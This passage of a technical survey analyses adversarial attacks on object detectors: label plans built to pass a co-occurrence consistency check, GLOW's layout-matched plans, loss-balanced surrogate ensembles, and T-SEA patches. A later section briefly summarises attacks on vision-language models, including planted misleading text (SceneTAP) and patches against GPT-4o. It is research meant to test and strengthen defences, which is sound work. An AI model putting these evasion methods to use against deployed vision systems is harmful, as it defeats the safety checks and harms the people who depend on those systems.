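The one-label plan had the highest consistent success rate of these four for every set of targets, and also on VOC images. It needs neither a co-occurrence matrix nor success probabilities. Bao and colleagues object that it is an ad hoc trick that would not work for an attacker who wants several different labels in the same image. That is true, but the tests here required only one. They did not include plans chosen with the success probability matrix, so it is unclear whether those would beat the one-label plan. For a defender, the result is probably more a sign of a weakness in the pairwise check than evidence about context.

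### How attacks fail

The published examples use RetinaNet as the victim detector with ε = 10. In the image where random labels turned three chairs into a dog, a bus and a bird, the zero-query attack also turned the victim chair into a dog. But it turned a second chair into another dog and the dining table into a person, and the check accepted this list of labels.

Some attacks remove the victim object from the output instead of relabelling it. The attacker wanted a sofa to become a bicycle in a room with a chair and a TV monitor. After two earlier queries, the few-query attack tried to turn both the sofa and the chair into bicycles, but the detector no longer reported the sofa at all. The zero-query attack made the chair a person and left the monitor alone, and the sofa became a bicycle. (The chair could have kept its label too, since chairs and bicycles do appear together in VOC photographs.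 The printed algorithm doesn't specify when an object keeps its label.)

The zero-query attack failed in the same way on the photograph of a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person, where the few-query attack had turned the dog into a boat. The plan was to keep the person's label and change the other three to "boat". The detector labeled the sofa a boat but no longer detected the dog or the cat. The researchers report that objects vanish more often at small perturbation budgets, where the perturbation may be strong enough to suppress the true label but not to produce the false one.

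In another image, the attacker tried to make the detector label a horse as a cat, but the detector labeled it a sheep. An unplanned label like this can also make the list fail the check.

These failures differ in how likely they are to expose the attacker. A missing dog will seldom set off the check because it leaves fewer labels to compare, but a clash between two labels will. The researchers describe the zero-query attack as extremely hard to detect because it needs only one attempt. Monitoring for repeated submissions would miss it, but the researchers don't report how many of the failed attempts set off the check.

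### One context model for both sides

The experiments assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the victim system's data and uses the same context model as the defender. The defender therefore checks a plan drawn from the attacker's matrix against the same counts. Cai, Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rarely holds in practice, where the two sides may have different images and only partly overlapping lists of classes.

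Yin and colleagues relaxed a similar assumption in ADC. Their grey-box attacker trained on other images and still did about as well as one with full access, which is some evidence that context learned from one set of images carries over to another. But their check scored learned features on a continuous scale. The pairwise check is more brittle because an attack fails if even one pair is missing from the defender's records.

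The 0.90 correlation between the VOC and COCO matrices gives the attacker little assurance of passing the check at η = 0, because that check depends on which entries are exactly zero. An attacker who counts pairs in COCO will find many rare combinations that a defender using VOC's roughly 5,000 training images has never recorded. The attacker could raise η when building the plan to keep only pairs common enough to appear in most collections, but this would leave fewer labels to choose from and might exclude the easiest changes.

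The researchers propose testing the attack with controlled differences between the attacker's and defender's data, label sets and context models. They also suggest giving the defender a different kind of context, such as one learned from pixels. Cai's 2024 dissertation repeats both proposals as future work.

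## Choosing a plan by its likeness to real scene layouts

A plan can pass the pairwise check and still describe an implausible photograph. The co-occurrence matrix records which classes appear together, but not their positions, sizes or numbers. Because cars and traffic lights often appear together, the check would accept a traffic light at the bottom of the image, larger than the car above it. It would also accept ten beds in one photograph as readily as ten books. Cai, Xie and colleagues added distances and sizes, but only for one pair of objects at a time.

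Bao and colleagues designed GLOW ("global layout aware" attacks) to choose plans that resemble whole photographs. They posted it in February 2023 and presented it at CVPR in 2024. GLOW finds an annotated photograph whose boxes are arranged like those in the image under attack and copies the photograph's labels. TOG then computes the perturbation from this plan as usual.

### Three kinds of request

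The attacks described so far start from a chosen victim object and a target label. GLOW accepts that request and two vaguer ones:

- Relabel a given object, such as turning the rightmost boat into a car.
- Make a class appear somewhere in the image, with the choice of object left to the algorithm.
- Make a given number of objects of a class appear, such as two cats.

In principle the last request could mix classes, such as a monitor and a mouse, but the experiments covered only two objects of the same class. Bao and colleagues limited them this way because they had no reliable way to avoid mismatched target labels, such as their example of a toilet and an elephant.

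### How GLOW builds a plan

If the request doesn't name a victim object, GLOW has to pick one. For each class, the researchers took all of its boxes in COCO's training annotations and described each by four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width, all as fractions of the image's dimensions. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these, which approximates the distribution of boxes by a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. With five curves, the score of a box $l$ for class $p$ is

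$$w_p(l) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q=1}^{5} \pi_q\,\mathcal{N}(l;\ \mu_q, \Sigma_q)$$

where $\pi_q$, $\mu_q$ and $\Sigma_q$ are the weight, mean and covariance of each curve. A high score means that objects of this class often have boxes of about this size in about this place. GLOW scores every object the surrogate detects and takes the highest, or the two highest if the request is for two. It never invents an object in an empty part of the image. It also scores the two boxes separately, so nothing in this step checks that they make sense as a pair.

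The other objects then need labels. With COCO's 80 classes and five other objects, there are 80⁵, or about 3.3 billion, possible combinations. GLOW considers only those it can copy from a real photograph:

1. Collect all the annotated photographs that contain the target class.
2. For each one, find the object of the target class that best overlaps the victim object. Call their IoU $s_1$. (If there are two victim objects, $s_1$ is the average.)
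3. Pair the remaining objects in the image with objects in the photograph, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. Call the average cost $s_2$.
4. Compute the score $s = s_1 - 0.5\,s_2$.
5. Take the photograph with the highest score, among those that match more than 95% of the objects, and copy its labels.

The cost of a pair depends on the differences between the boxes' four numbers and on their generalised IoU, a version of IoU that still separates near boxes from distant ones when they don't overlap. (The printed equation maximises this cost, but the text describes minimising it, which is surely what the researchers meant.)

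Suppose an image shows a bird near the top, a cow at the lower left and a horse at the lower right, and the request is for a kite. The bird's box gets the highest score for "kite", so the bird becomes the victim object. Here are three invented reference photographs:

| Photograph | Overlap of kite and bird ($s_1$) | Average cost of other pairs ($s_2$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: kite, car, person | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
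| B: kite, dog, bench | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| C: kite, person | 1.00 | not applicable | rejected |

In photograph A, the car is to the right of the cow's position by 5% of the image's width, and the person is below the horse's position by 5% of the image's height. With one minus the generalised IoU as the overlap term, pairing the cow with the car and the horse with the person gives a total mismatch of 0.34 + 0.27 = 0.61. The opposite pairing gives 4.63. Photograph B has a kite exactly where the bird is, but its other objects are in the wrong places. Photograph C has only one object to pair with the cow and the horse, so it fails the 95% rule, which requires a partner for every object in an image with 20 objects or fewer. GLOW therefore chooses photograph A, and the plan is "kite, car, person" in the boxes of the bird, the cow and the horse.

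Because the labels all come from one photograph, every pair has appeared together at least once. The plan therefore passes the pairwise check at η = 0, provided the defender counted pairs in the same photographs. This removes the clashes between helper labels that the printed algorithm of Cai, Rane and colleagues allows. It also rules out the combination of dog, bed and surfboard, unless some photograph shows all three.

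The drawback is that GLOW doesn't account for how easy each change is. The matching doesn't use the cow's original label, so the cow becomes a car even if the perturbation could much more easily turn it into a sheep. GLOW also has only loose control over how many objects get each label. A photograph with 30 objects tends to match well because it has many boxes to choose from, and the score doesn't penalise the objects left over. If the request is for two elephants and the best-matching photograph shows a herd, the matching as described could label a third object "elephant" too.

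### Measuring whether a layout is plausible

Bao and colleagues tested GLOW on 3,792 images from COCO's validation set and 500 from VOC. For COCO, the surrogate was Faster R-CNN and the victim detector was DETR. For VOC, the surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLO, and the victim was RetinaNet. The main tests used ε = 30, and all attacks on victim detectors were zero-query. When the request named a victim object, that object was always the largest one the surrogate detected with confidence above 0.85. Bao and colleagues argue that large, confidently detected objects are harder to relabel, so the rates from these tests are not directly comparable with those for randomly chosen victims.

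The target label was always absent from the image. The researchers ranked the absent classes by their average distance from the labels in the scene, using word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together). They then chose one distant, one intermediate and one close class for each image.

Besides the consistent success rate, they used four new conditions to score the results:

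- Layout: the detector's output must resemble at least one annotated photograph. An object counts as a match if the photograph has the same label in a box with IoU above 0.5, and more than half of the objects must match.
- Position: the victim object's box must score above 0.02 on the mixture model for the target class.
- Existence: the target label must appear somewhere in the output, on any object.
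- Count: the output must contain the requested number of objects of the target class.

Both the layout and the position conditions favour GLOW by design. GLOW picks the victim object by maximising the position score, and it copies labels from the same annotations that the layout condition uses for comparison. A defender who compares the plans with different photographs might find them less realistic.

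The layout condition would also be a poor way to detect attacks. When the plain attack had full access to the detector on COCO images, only 17% to 23% of its consistent successes met the condition. That attack is meant to change only the victim's label, so many unaltered photographs would probably fail too. Bao and colleagues don't report how many unaltered photographs fail. They also didn't test GLOW against SCENE-BERT, which uses positions too.

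### A 30% gain on very low rates

Each table cell shows the consistent success rate on the left and, on the right, the share of all attacks that also met the layout condition. Both are percentages, for zero-query attacks on a given object with ε = 30.

| Plan | COCO, least related targets | COCO, middle | COCO, most related | VOC, least related | VOC, middle | VOC, most related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
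| Victim object only | 8 / 1 | 16 / 2 | 23 / 3 | 13 / 4 | 19 / 8 | 27 / 13 |
| Random labels | 12 / 1 | 21 / 3 | 27 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 17 / 4 | 26 / 6 |
| Context-based labels (2021 method) | 18 / 1 | 29 / 2 | 34 / 2 | 8 / 3 | 19 / 8 | 30 / 11 |
| Target label for every object | 21 / 1 | 34 / 3 | 38 / 3 | 10 / 4 | 22 / 11 | 31 / 11 |
| GLOW | 21 / 2 | 30 / 3 | 35 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 22 / 12 | 33 / 18 |

Bao and colleagues report that GLOW improves on existing methods by about 30% on average once the layout condition applies. In the table, GLOW's gains over the best alternative in the six columns are 100%, 0%, 0%, 25%, 9% and 38%, which average 29%. More than half of that average comes from the first column, where GLOW succeeded 2% of the time and the alternatives 1%.

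Of 3,792 images, 2% is about 76 successes and 1% is about 38. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the actual counts could be as close as 57 and 56 or as far apart as 94 and 19. Without that column, the average gain is about 15%. The same calculation for attacks with full access gives 16%.

The best evidence for GLOW is in the last column, where it succeeded on about 90 of 500 VOC images and the next best plan succeeded on about 65. But on COCO images, even with the easiest targets, attacks produced a plausible false scene only 4% of the time. With ε = 10, no plan exceeded 2%, and GLOW had no advantage.

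GLOW does choose more plausible scenes, but another test on VOC images suggests that very little of a planned scene carries over to another detector. On the surrogate, Faster R-CNN, GLOW met both conditions 46% to 56% of the time, compared with 32% to 48% for the plain attack. On DETR, with the same kind of images, GLOW's rate fell to between 2% and 8%, and the plain attack's rate was within one point of it.

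Every method did better when the target label was close in meaning to the objects in the scene. Context may not be the reason, since Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They used language models and a lexical database to choose the target labels nearest in meaning to the true one and farthest from it. Averaged over several attacks and classifiers, targeted attacks succeeded 46% to 56% of the time for near labels and 39% to 44% for far ones. Some of the difficulty therefore probably comes from changing one class into a very different one, whatever else is in the picture.

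### Giving every object the target label

The one-label plan, which gives every object the target label, also did well at the larger budget. It matched or beat GLOW's consistent success rate for all three sets of COCO targets and trailed it by at most two points on VOC. Bao and colleagues see this as a reason to use stricter measures than co-occurrence.

However, the layout condition doesn't fully solve the problem. With full access to the detector on COCO images, the one-label plan met the pairwise and layout conditions 18% of the time for each set of targets. GLOW met them 20% to 22% of the time, and the context-based labels of the 2021 method only 7% to 9%. So on a measure of layout, giving every object the same label, such as "elephant", did about twice as well as choosing labels by co-occurrence. COCO contains many photographs of herds, crowds and piles of fruit, and an output only has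 to match half of one of them. A plan with four different labels can only match a photograph that has most of those classes in the right places.

Counting objects is a better remedy. When the request was for exactly two objects, an attack succeeded only if the victim objects had the right labels, the positions were plausible and the count was right. With full access to the detector on COCO images, the one-label plan met these conditions only 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 48% to 53% for GLOW and 35% to 50% for the plain attack. A defender can't use this measure directly because they don't know how many objects the attacker wanted. But a check on how many objects of each class usually appear together would catch some one-label plans, such as a street with ten stop signs.

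### The vaguer requests

When the request was only to make a class appear, GLOW chose the victim object with its mixture model, and every other method chose one at random. In zero-query attacks on COCO images, GLOW put the target label on its chosen object, in a plausible position, 17% to 29% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for the one-label plan. With the existence and layout conditions instead, the rates were 3% to 5% for GLOW and 2% to 5% for the one-label plan.

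GLOW has two advantages in this comparison, because it picks a better-placed object and also copies labels from a matching photograph. Giving the other methods the object that GLOW picked could have separated the two effects. The first measure includes the score that GLOW maximises, so the choice of object could account for much of its lead.

Requests for two objects almost always failed without access to the victim detector. In the main tests, no method met the label, position and count conditions more than 4% of the time on either dataset. VOC images also offer few plans to choose from. About 38% contain just two objects, so every method that relabels two objects has the same plan for those images.

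### What people found realistic

Bao and colleagues also asked three people to compare the methods. Each comparison showed the labelled boxes that a detector reported after two attacks on the same image, without naming the attacks. The closest COCO layout appeared beside each result. The raters chose the more realistic result or "undecided".

The published tables give two votes for each pair of methods, one for attacks with full access and one for zero-query attacks. The votes for GLOW and the plain attack, on the least related targets, were:

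| Images and request | GLOW preferred (apparently full access) | Plain attack preferred (apparently zero-query) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, given object | 91% | 52% |
| COCO, one object anywhere | 91% | 53% |
| COCO, two objects | 93% | 58% |
| VOC, given object | 76% | 22% |
| VOC, one object anywhere | 78% | 24% |
| VOC, two objects | 76% | 32% |

The two columns must come from different settings, because 91% and 52% can't both be shares of the same vote. The lopsided column is very likely for full access, where the detector reports most of the planned scene and the plans look most different. If so, raters usually found the plain attack more realistic than GLOW on COCO images in the black-box setting.

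That result makes sense because the raters judged only whether the scene looked realistic, not whether the attack had worked. With the least related targets, a plain attack mostly fails, which leaves the output close to the original photograph and therefore realistic by definition. A GLOW attack that partly succeeds instead leaves a mixture of true and false labels. It is less clear why the raters preferred GLOW on VOC images in both settings.

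GLOW did better against the 2021 context-based method on COCO than on VOC. Raters preferred the older method in 29% to 37% of comparisons on COCO and 37% to 50% on VOC. These figures are probably from the zero-query votes.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the votes support their measures of layout. But the raters saw each result next to its closest COCO layout, so they may have judged it by that resemblance, which is nearly what the layout condition computes. A test without the reference layouts would be more independent. Bao and colleagues also don't report how often the three raters agreed.

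### Later work on planning

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to build on GLOW's idea of planning a detector's full list of labels and boxes. Researchers have instead used language models to plan other kinds of attack, mostly against models that describe images or answer questions about them.

Bao and colleagues note that GLOW can't handle a request such as turning the furthest brown chair into a lamb, which requires understanding both language and the scene. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the language part in *DarkLLM*. They trained a language model with about a billion parameters to convert written instructions into perturbations, and tested it on the image-text model CLIP, the segmentation model SAM and several commercial multimodal models. As they describe it, though, the network that produces the perturbation receives the instruction and random noise but not the image,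 so it can't arrange false labels to fit the objects in a particular photograph.

Other attacks use the scene to decide where to put something visible. In *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a language model chooses a misleading word, a surface to put it on and a style that blends in. The researchers first tried different kinds of word on 100 image-question pairs. Words that suited both the question and the image misled the model under attack most often. For a question about what was on someone's wrist, for example, "bracelet" suited both, while "Jessica" suited neither. This agrees with the idea behind helper objects, but here the model was misled by text it read, not by a perturbed detection. The researchers also warn that making text fit the scene rules out some of the most effective places for it.

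*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o to choose a physically plausible region of a driving scene for an adversarial patch. With a stop sign as the target, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o itself on 40.3% of 992 images, compared with 34.3% for the best earlier method. The patch's location, shape and content were optimised together, so this comparison doesn't show how much choosing the location helped.

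*Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) is closer to GLOW in that it also deals with the rest of the scene. It describes an attack that hides one object from vision-language models while preserving the image's other content, so the attacker doesn't need a plan of false labels.

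## Attacks computed on several surrogate detectors

The tests of GLOW showed that very little of a planned false scene carries over to another detector. An attacker can try to improve this transfer without changing the plan, by computing the perturbation on an ensemble of several surrogate detectors at once.

In March 2023, Cai, Tan and Asif tested ensembles on the test bed that Cai, Xie and colleagues had used for helper objects. The results allow a rough comparison of how much an attacker gains from a better ensemble and from a better plan, although the experiments differ in several ways.

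### Why a second surrogate should help

A perturbation computed on one detector can exploit quirks that no other detector shares. If it also has to fool a second detector with a different design, the quirks of either one become less useful, and the perturbation has to rely more on features that both use. An unseen detector trained for the same task probably uses many of those features too.

Using several surrogates also protects the attacker against a bad choice of surrogate. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes attacks on pedestrian detectors that use adversarial patches, which are visible patterns rather than faint changes to the whole image. A patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, but patches computed on YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patches also transferred better from Deformable DETR to YOLO models (about 74% success) than from YOLO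 models to Deformable DETR (16% to 62%).

As in the attack with helper objects, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, here for any number $N$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_i\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the i-th surrogate, with loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ and weight $\alpha_i$. Equal weights work reasonably well for classifiers but not for detectors, whose losses differ much more in size. Cai, Tan and Asif found that YOLOv3's loss for a targeted attack was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's over 500 VOC images.

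With equal weights, the attack therefore mostly ignores Faster R-CNN. At ε = 10, its success rate was 91.5% on YOLOv3 but only 27.9% on Faster R-CNN, and it averaged 9.8% on five victim detectors.

### Balancing the losses

The remedy that Cai, Tan and Asif propose is to give each surrogate a weight inversely proportional to its loss:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_j}{N\,\mathcal{L}_i}$$

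Suppose YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1. The sum is 61, so YOLOv3 gets a weight of 61/120, or about 0.51, and Faster R-CNN gets 61/2, or 30.5. Both weighted losses are then 30.5. The attacker calculates these weights for every image and target label, using only the surrogates.

The balanced weights can reverse the direction in which the attacker changes a pixel value. Suppose that raising one pixel value by a small unit would lower YOLOv3's loss by 6 and raise Faster R-CNN's by 0.3. With equal weights, the total loss falls by 5.7, so the attacker raises the value. With the balanced weights, YOLOv3's term falls by 3.05 and Faster R-CNN's rises by 9.15. The total would rise by 6.1, so the attacker lowers the value instead.

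Balancing raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1% and lowered it by only about 6 points on YOLOv3. The average success rate on the victim detectors rose from 9.8% to 27.9% without any queries.

The formula is fairly crude. It equalises the losses, but the update depends on their gradients, and a detector with a large loss can still have a small gradient. The attacker also sets the weights at the start, so the losses may become unbalanced again if one falls faster than the other.

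### Adjusting the weights with queries

Balanced weights treat all surrogates as equally useful, but a particular victim detector may resemble one of them more than the others. Cai, Tan and Asif use a few queries to adjust the weights for each image:

1. Start with the balanced weights and compute a perturbation.
2. Submit the perturbed image to the victim detector, and stop if the attack succeeds.
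3. Otherwise, choose one surrogate. Compute new perturbations with its weight slightly higher and slightly lower, and test them on the victim detector.
4. Keep the weight that gives the lowest victim loss, then do the same for the next surrogate.

Each round tests two values, so five queries allow only two or three rounds. Five queries still raised the average success rate on the victim detectors from 27.9% to 48.7% at ε = 10. Most of the improvement came from the first two steps, and success rates levelled off as the number of queries approached ten.

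Good starting weights matter as much as the queries. When the attacker started with equal weights and adjusted them over five queries, the average was only 24.2%, lower than the balanced ensemble achieved with no queries. This version corresponds to BASES, an earlier attack designed mainly for classifiers.

Some of the gain from queries may come simply from making several attempts. Success on the surrogates also rose, from 71.1% to 86.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 85.7% to 96.9% on YOLOv3, although the weights were adjusted to suit the victim. Trying five random sets of weights near the balanced ones would show how much the feedback contributes.

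The attacker also needs more feedback here than in the attack with helper objects, which needs only labels and boxes. To compare two sets of weights by the victim's loss, the attacker needs some measure of how close each failed attempt came to succeeding.

### From one surrogate to five

Cai, Tan and Asif then added surrogates one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent on VOC images with ε = 10 and five queries.

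| Surrogates | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 28.7 |
| + YOLOv3 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 | 48.7 |
| + FCOS | 63.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 57.4 |
| + Grid R-CNN | 68.7 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 66.3 |
| + SSD | 68.9 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 53.2 | 67.7 |

The jump from one surrogate to two is misleading because a single surrogate has no weights to adjust, so the first row is in effect a zero-query attack, while the other rows benefit from queries. Without queries, the balanced pair averaged 27.9%, slightly less than the 28.7% for Faster R-CNN alone. On these victims, adding YOLOv3 therefore did not help on average until the attacker could adjust the weights. This supports ensembles less strongly than the paper's statement that targeted attacks from a single surrogate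 are "rarely successful" suggests.

The later rows are easier to compare because they all use five queries. The third and fourth surrogates each added about 9 points, but the fifth, SSD, added only 1.4. Since the researchers added the detectors in a fixed order, the small gain could mean that four surrogates are enough or that SSD, an older design, contributes little. Five queries are also too few to try changing each of the five weights.

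The paper reports results without queries for larger ensembles of semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel, but not for larger ensembles of detectors. Without queries, a targeted attack computed on one surrogate gave the desired label to an average of 23% of the chosen pixels. The average was 31% with two surrogates, 27% with three, and 36% with four or five. With 20 queries, it was 66% with two surrogates and 80% with five.

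An ensemble also needs surrogates that perform the victim's task. Perturbations computed on detectors had little effect on a segmentation model, and those computed on segmentation models almost never fooled a detector. When Cai, Tan and Asif combined two detectors and two segmentation models as surrogates, a single perturbation with ε = 10 achieved 60% to 70% on both RetinaNet and the segmentation model PSPNet.

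Using more surrogates slows the attack. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, each query took about 0.5 seconds with two surrogate detectors and 1 second with five, so an attack with five queries would take about 2.5 or 5 seconds per image. The researchers note that extra surrogates also use more memory, but give no figures. Finding suitable surrogates may be a bigger obstacle if the victim model detects unusual classes, because the method needs several different detectors for the same task.

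### Comparison with context-based plans

Cai, Tan and Asif compared their ensemble with the attack based on helper objects, using Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as the surrogates for both. The table shows the mean success rate on the five victim detectors, calculated from the published results. (It leaves out Deformable DETR, which was a victim only in the earlier paper.)

| Images and budget | Equal weights, no queries | Balanced weights, no queries | Context-based plan, up to six queries | Balanced and adjusted weights, five queries |
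|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ε = 10 | 9.8 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 48.7 |
| VOC, ε = 20 | 17.1 | 43.0 | 43.2 | 67.3 |
| VOC, ε = 30 | 19.1 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| COCO, ε = 10 | 4.6 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 30.6 |
| COCO, ε = 20 | 9.2 | 26.5 | 27.8 | 49.7 |
| COCO, ε = 30 | 10.5 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 57.6 |

Without queries, the balanced ensemble did about as well as the context-based attack did with queries. With five queries, the ensemble did much better, beating the context-based attack by 4.6 to 38.6 points in all 30 comparisons on individual victims.

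The two middle columns are nearly tied overall, but the results differ greatly between victims. These are the VOC results in per cent, with the higher figure in each pair in bold.

| Victim detector | Balanced, ε = 10 | Context, ε = 10 | Balanced, ε = 20 | Context, ε = 20 | Balanced, ε = 30 | Context, ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | **30.9** | 22.6 | **41.0** | 35.2 | **48.8** | 42.0 |
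| Libra R-CNN | **33.4** | 20.4 | **50.4** | 38.4 | **56.8** | 44.2 |
| FoveaBox | 27.2 | **33.6** | 44.8 | **51.6** | 45.6 | **56.8** |
| FreeAnchor | 36.0 | **39.2** | **57.0** | 56.6 | 59.6 | **63.6** |
| DETR | 12.2 | **20.2** | 21.6 | **34.0** | 29.2 | **40.2** |

The pattern on COCO was almost the same. On both datasets and at all three budgets, the balanced ensemble did better on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN, and the context-based attack did better on FoveaBox and DETR. The context-based attack also did better on FreeAnchor in five of the six settings.

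The victim-only attack of Cai, Xie and colleagues helps to explain this. It used the same two surrogates with fixed weights, and averaged 16.4% on these five victims at ε = 10. Helper objects improved on it by 8.8 to 11.8 points on every victim. The balanced ensemble improved on it by 24.2 points on Libra R-CNN and 17.1 on RetinaNet, but only 5.0 on FoveaBox and 2.6 on DETR. Libra R-CNN is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN, which is probably why the attack transfers better to it once Faster R-CNN has more influence. DETR resembles neither surrogate. Balancing the surrogates seems to help little against such a victim, while helper objects (or the extra attempts that come with them) still help.

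### How fair is the comparison?

The context-based figures are taken from the earlier paper, so the two attacks were not run under the same conditions. According to Cai, Tan and Asif, the earlier attack gave Faster R-CNN four times the weight of YOLOv3. If YOLOv3's loss is 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, its weighted term would still be 15 times as large. Cai, Xie and colleagues had said their weights balanced the losses, but a four-to-one ratio apparently did not.

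The weights can't explain all of the difference between the two papers, though. The victim-only attack from 2021 succeeded on YOLOv3 53.8% of the time at ε = 10. The 2023 attack succeeded 91.5% of the time with equal weights and 85.7% with balanced weights, which favoured Faster R-CNN by roughly 60 to 1. The older ratio of 4 to 1 is between those two settings, so it should have given a success rate of around 90%. Something else must have made the newer attack stronger, perhaps the number of iterations or the step size.

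A later version of the context-based attack also did much better than the original. Cai, Rane and colleagues ran it as a baseline in 2022, computing the attacks on Faster R-CNN alone and counting only those that passed the pairwise check. The table gives mean success rates in per cent on the three victim detectors that all three papers share: RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox.

| Budget | Context-based attack, 2021 | Context-based attack, 2022 | Adjusted ensemble, 2023 |
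|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | two | one | two |
| Must pass pairwise check | no | yes | no |
| ε = 10 | 25.5 | 40.7 | 52.3 |
| ε = 20 | 41.7 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| ε = 30 | 47.7 | 67.6 | 79.5 |

Against the 2022 version, the ensemble's lead shrinks from 27–32 points to 8–12, and to one point on FoveaBox at ε = 10. The remaining lead might disappear if the ensemble attacks also had to pass the check, since they change only one object in the scene, but nobody appears to have tested this. The 2022 attack also had one more attempt than the ensemble.

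Zero-query attacks are easier to compare because they use no feedback. The next table gives their percentage success rates on VOC at ε = 20. The context-based plan comes from the method that uses the success probability matrix.

| Zero-query attack | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-based plan, Faster R-CNN only | 44.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| Balanced Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | 41.0 | 50.4 | 44.8 |
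| Balanced Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR | 47.2 | 38.5 | 37.5 |

The context-based plan beat the Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 pair on all three victims, using one surrogate instead of two and a stricter measure of success. Its lead is small on the first two victims and depends on the perturbation budget. Averaged over all three victims, the balanced pair led by 30.5% to 26.3% at ε = 10, but the plan led by 53.5% to 50.4% at ε = 30. Larger budgets may favour the plan because it has to change several objects at once.

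The ensemble clearly outperforms the zero-query attack when the ensemble uses five queries, but not in general when it uses none. The supplement to the 2023 paper states that the ensemble is clearly better without making this distinction. The zero-query attack also has the advantage of relabelling objects that overlap the victim object.

The last row of the table shows the effect of replacing YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR. (The percentages suggest that this test used about 200 images instead of 500.) Against DETR, the new pair succeeded 26.5% of the time without queries and 56.0% with them, compared with 21.6% and 48.0% for the original pair. A transformer surrogate seems to help against a transformer victim, but without queries the new pair did worse than the original against Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox.

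### Combining a plan with an ensemble

The plan determines the output $y^*$ that the attacker aims for, and the ensemble determines which losses the attacker minimises to reach it. An attacker could therefore use the $y^*$ from a context-based plan as the target in the balanced loss.

The attack with helper objects combines a context-based plan with several surrogate detectors, as does GLOW in its main tests on VOC images. No published test appears to combine a context-based plan with balanced or adjusted weights for the surrogates.

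Combining helper objects with balanced weights might improve the attack by less than the sum of their separate gains. On VOC at ε = 10, each came with an improvement of about 11 points over the 2021 victim-only attack, but they may succeed on many of the same easy images. A longer plan also gives each surrogate more labels to change, and the attacker would have to recalculate the weights for every new plan because the losses depend on $y^*$. With only five queries, the attacker would have to choose after each failure between adding a helper and adjusting a weight.

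A fair test would run four attacks on the same images with the same number of queries, pairing a victim-only or context-based plan with fixed or balanced weights. Measuring success with and without the pairwise check would also show whether the ensemble needs a plan to get past a defence.

### Imitating an ensemble with one detector

An attacker who has only one suitable detector can create variations of it. *T-SEA* ("transfer-based self-ensemble attack"; Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to compute a visible patch that hides people from detectors.

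They compare optimising a patch with training a model. A model trained on too few examples fits them well but does badly on new ones. In standard learning theory, the gap between the two shrinks roughly as

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log c}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $c$ measures the complexity of what is being learned. For a patch, the surrogate detectors are part of the training data. T-SEA therefore tries to increase $N$ by varying the images and the detector, and to reduce $c$ by restricting the patch:

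- It slightly crops, rotates and recolours the training images.
- It randomly changes the detector's residual blocks, which add a computed correction to their input. Half the time a block works normally, and otherwise T-SEA multiplies the correction by a random number between 0 and 2. This technique is called ShakeDrop.
- It usually blanks out a random square of the patch during training, so that the effect doesn't depend on one small area.

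The theory is more of an analogy than a guarantee, because altered copies of one detector are not independent examples. They have much more in common than separately designed detectors do.

Huang and colleagues tested eight detectors, using each in turn as the surrogate and the other seven as victims. They counted each detector's output on the clean images as correct, so the mAP without a patch was 100. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, T-SEA lowered the victims' average mAP to 9.2, compared with 36.5 for AdvPatch, the 2019 method it builds on. T-SEA's average depended heavily on the surrogate, ranging from 9.2 with YOLOv2 to 47.9 with the small model YOLOv3-tiny. Covering part of each person with a plain grey patch was enough to lower mAP to between 62 and 82.

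Most of the improvement with YOLOv2 came from a better learning-rate schedule and a smaller patch during training, which reduced the average from 36.5 to 16.6. The imitation ensemble's three kinds of variation then reduced it to 9.2.

These figures can't be compared with the success rates for targeted attacks, because hiding people with a visible patch is a different task. Huang and colleagues did not compare T-SEA with a real ensemble. They also did not test transformer detectors, and they note that their version of ShakeDrop can't be applied to these directly.

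### Ensembles since 2025

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested it on SSD, which was not a surrogate. On COCO images, the patch lowered SSD's mAP to 32.1, compared with 40.1 for T-SEA, which was computed on YOLOv5 alone, and 52.1 for a plain white patch. T-SEA did slightly worse than AdvPatch on every detector in these tests, so its advantage may depend on the training and test conditions.

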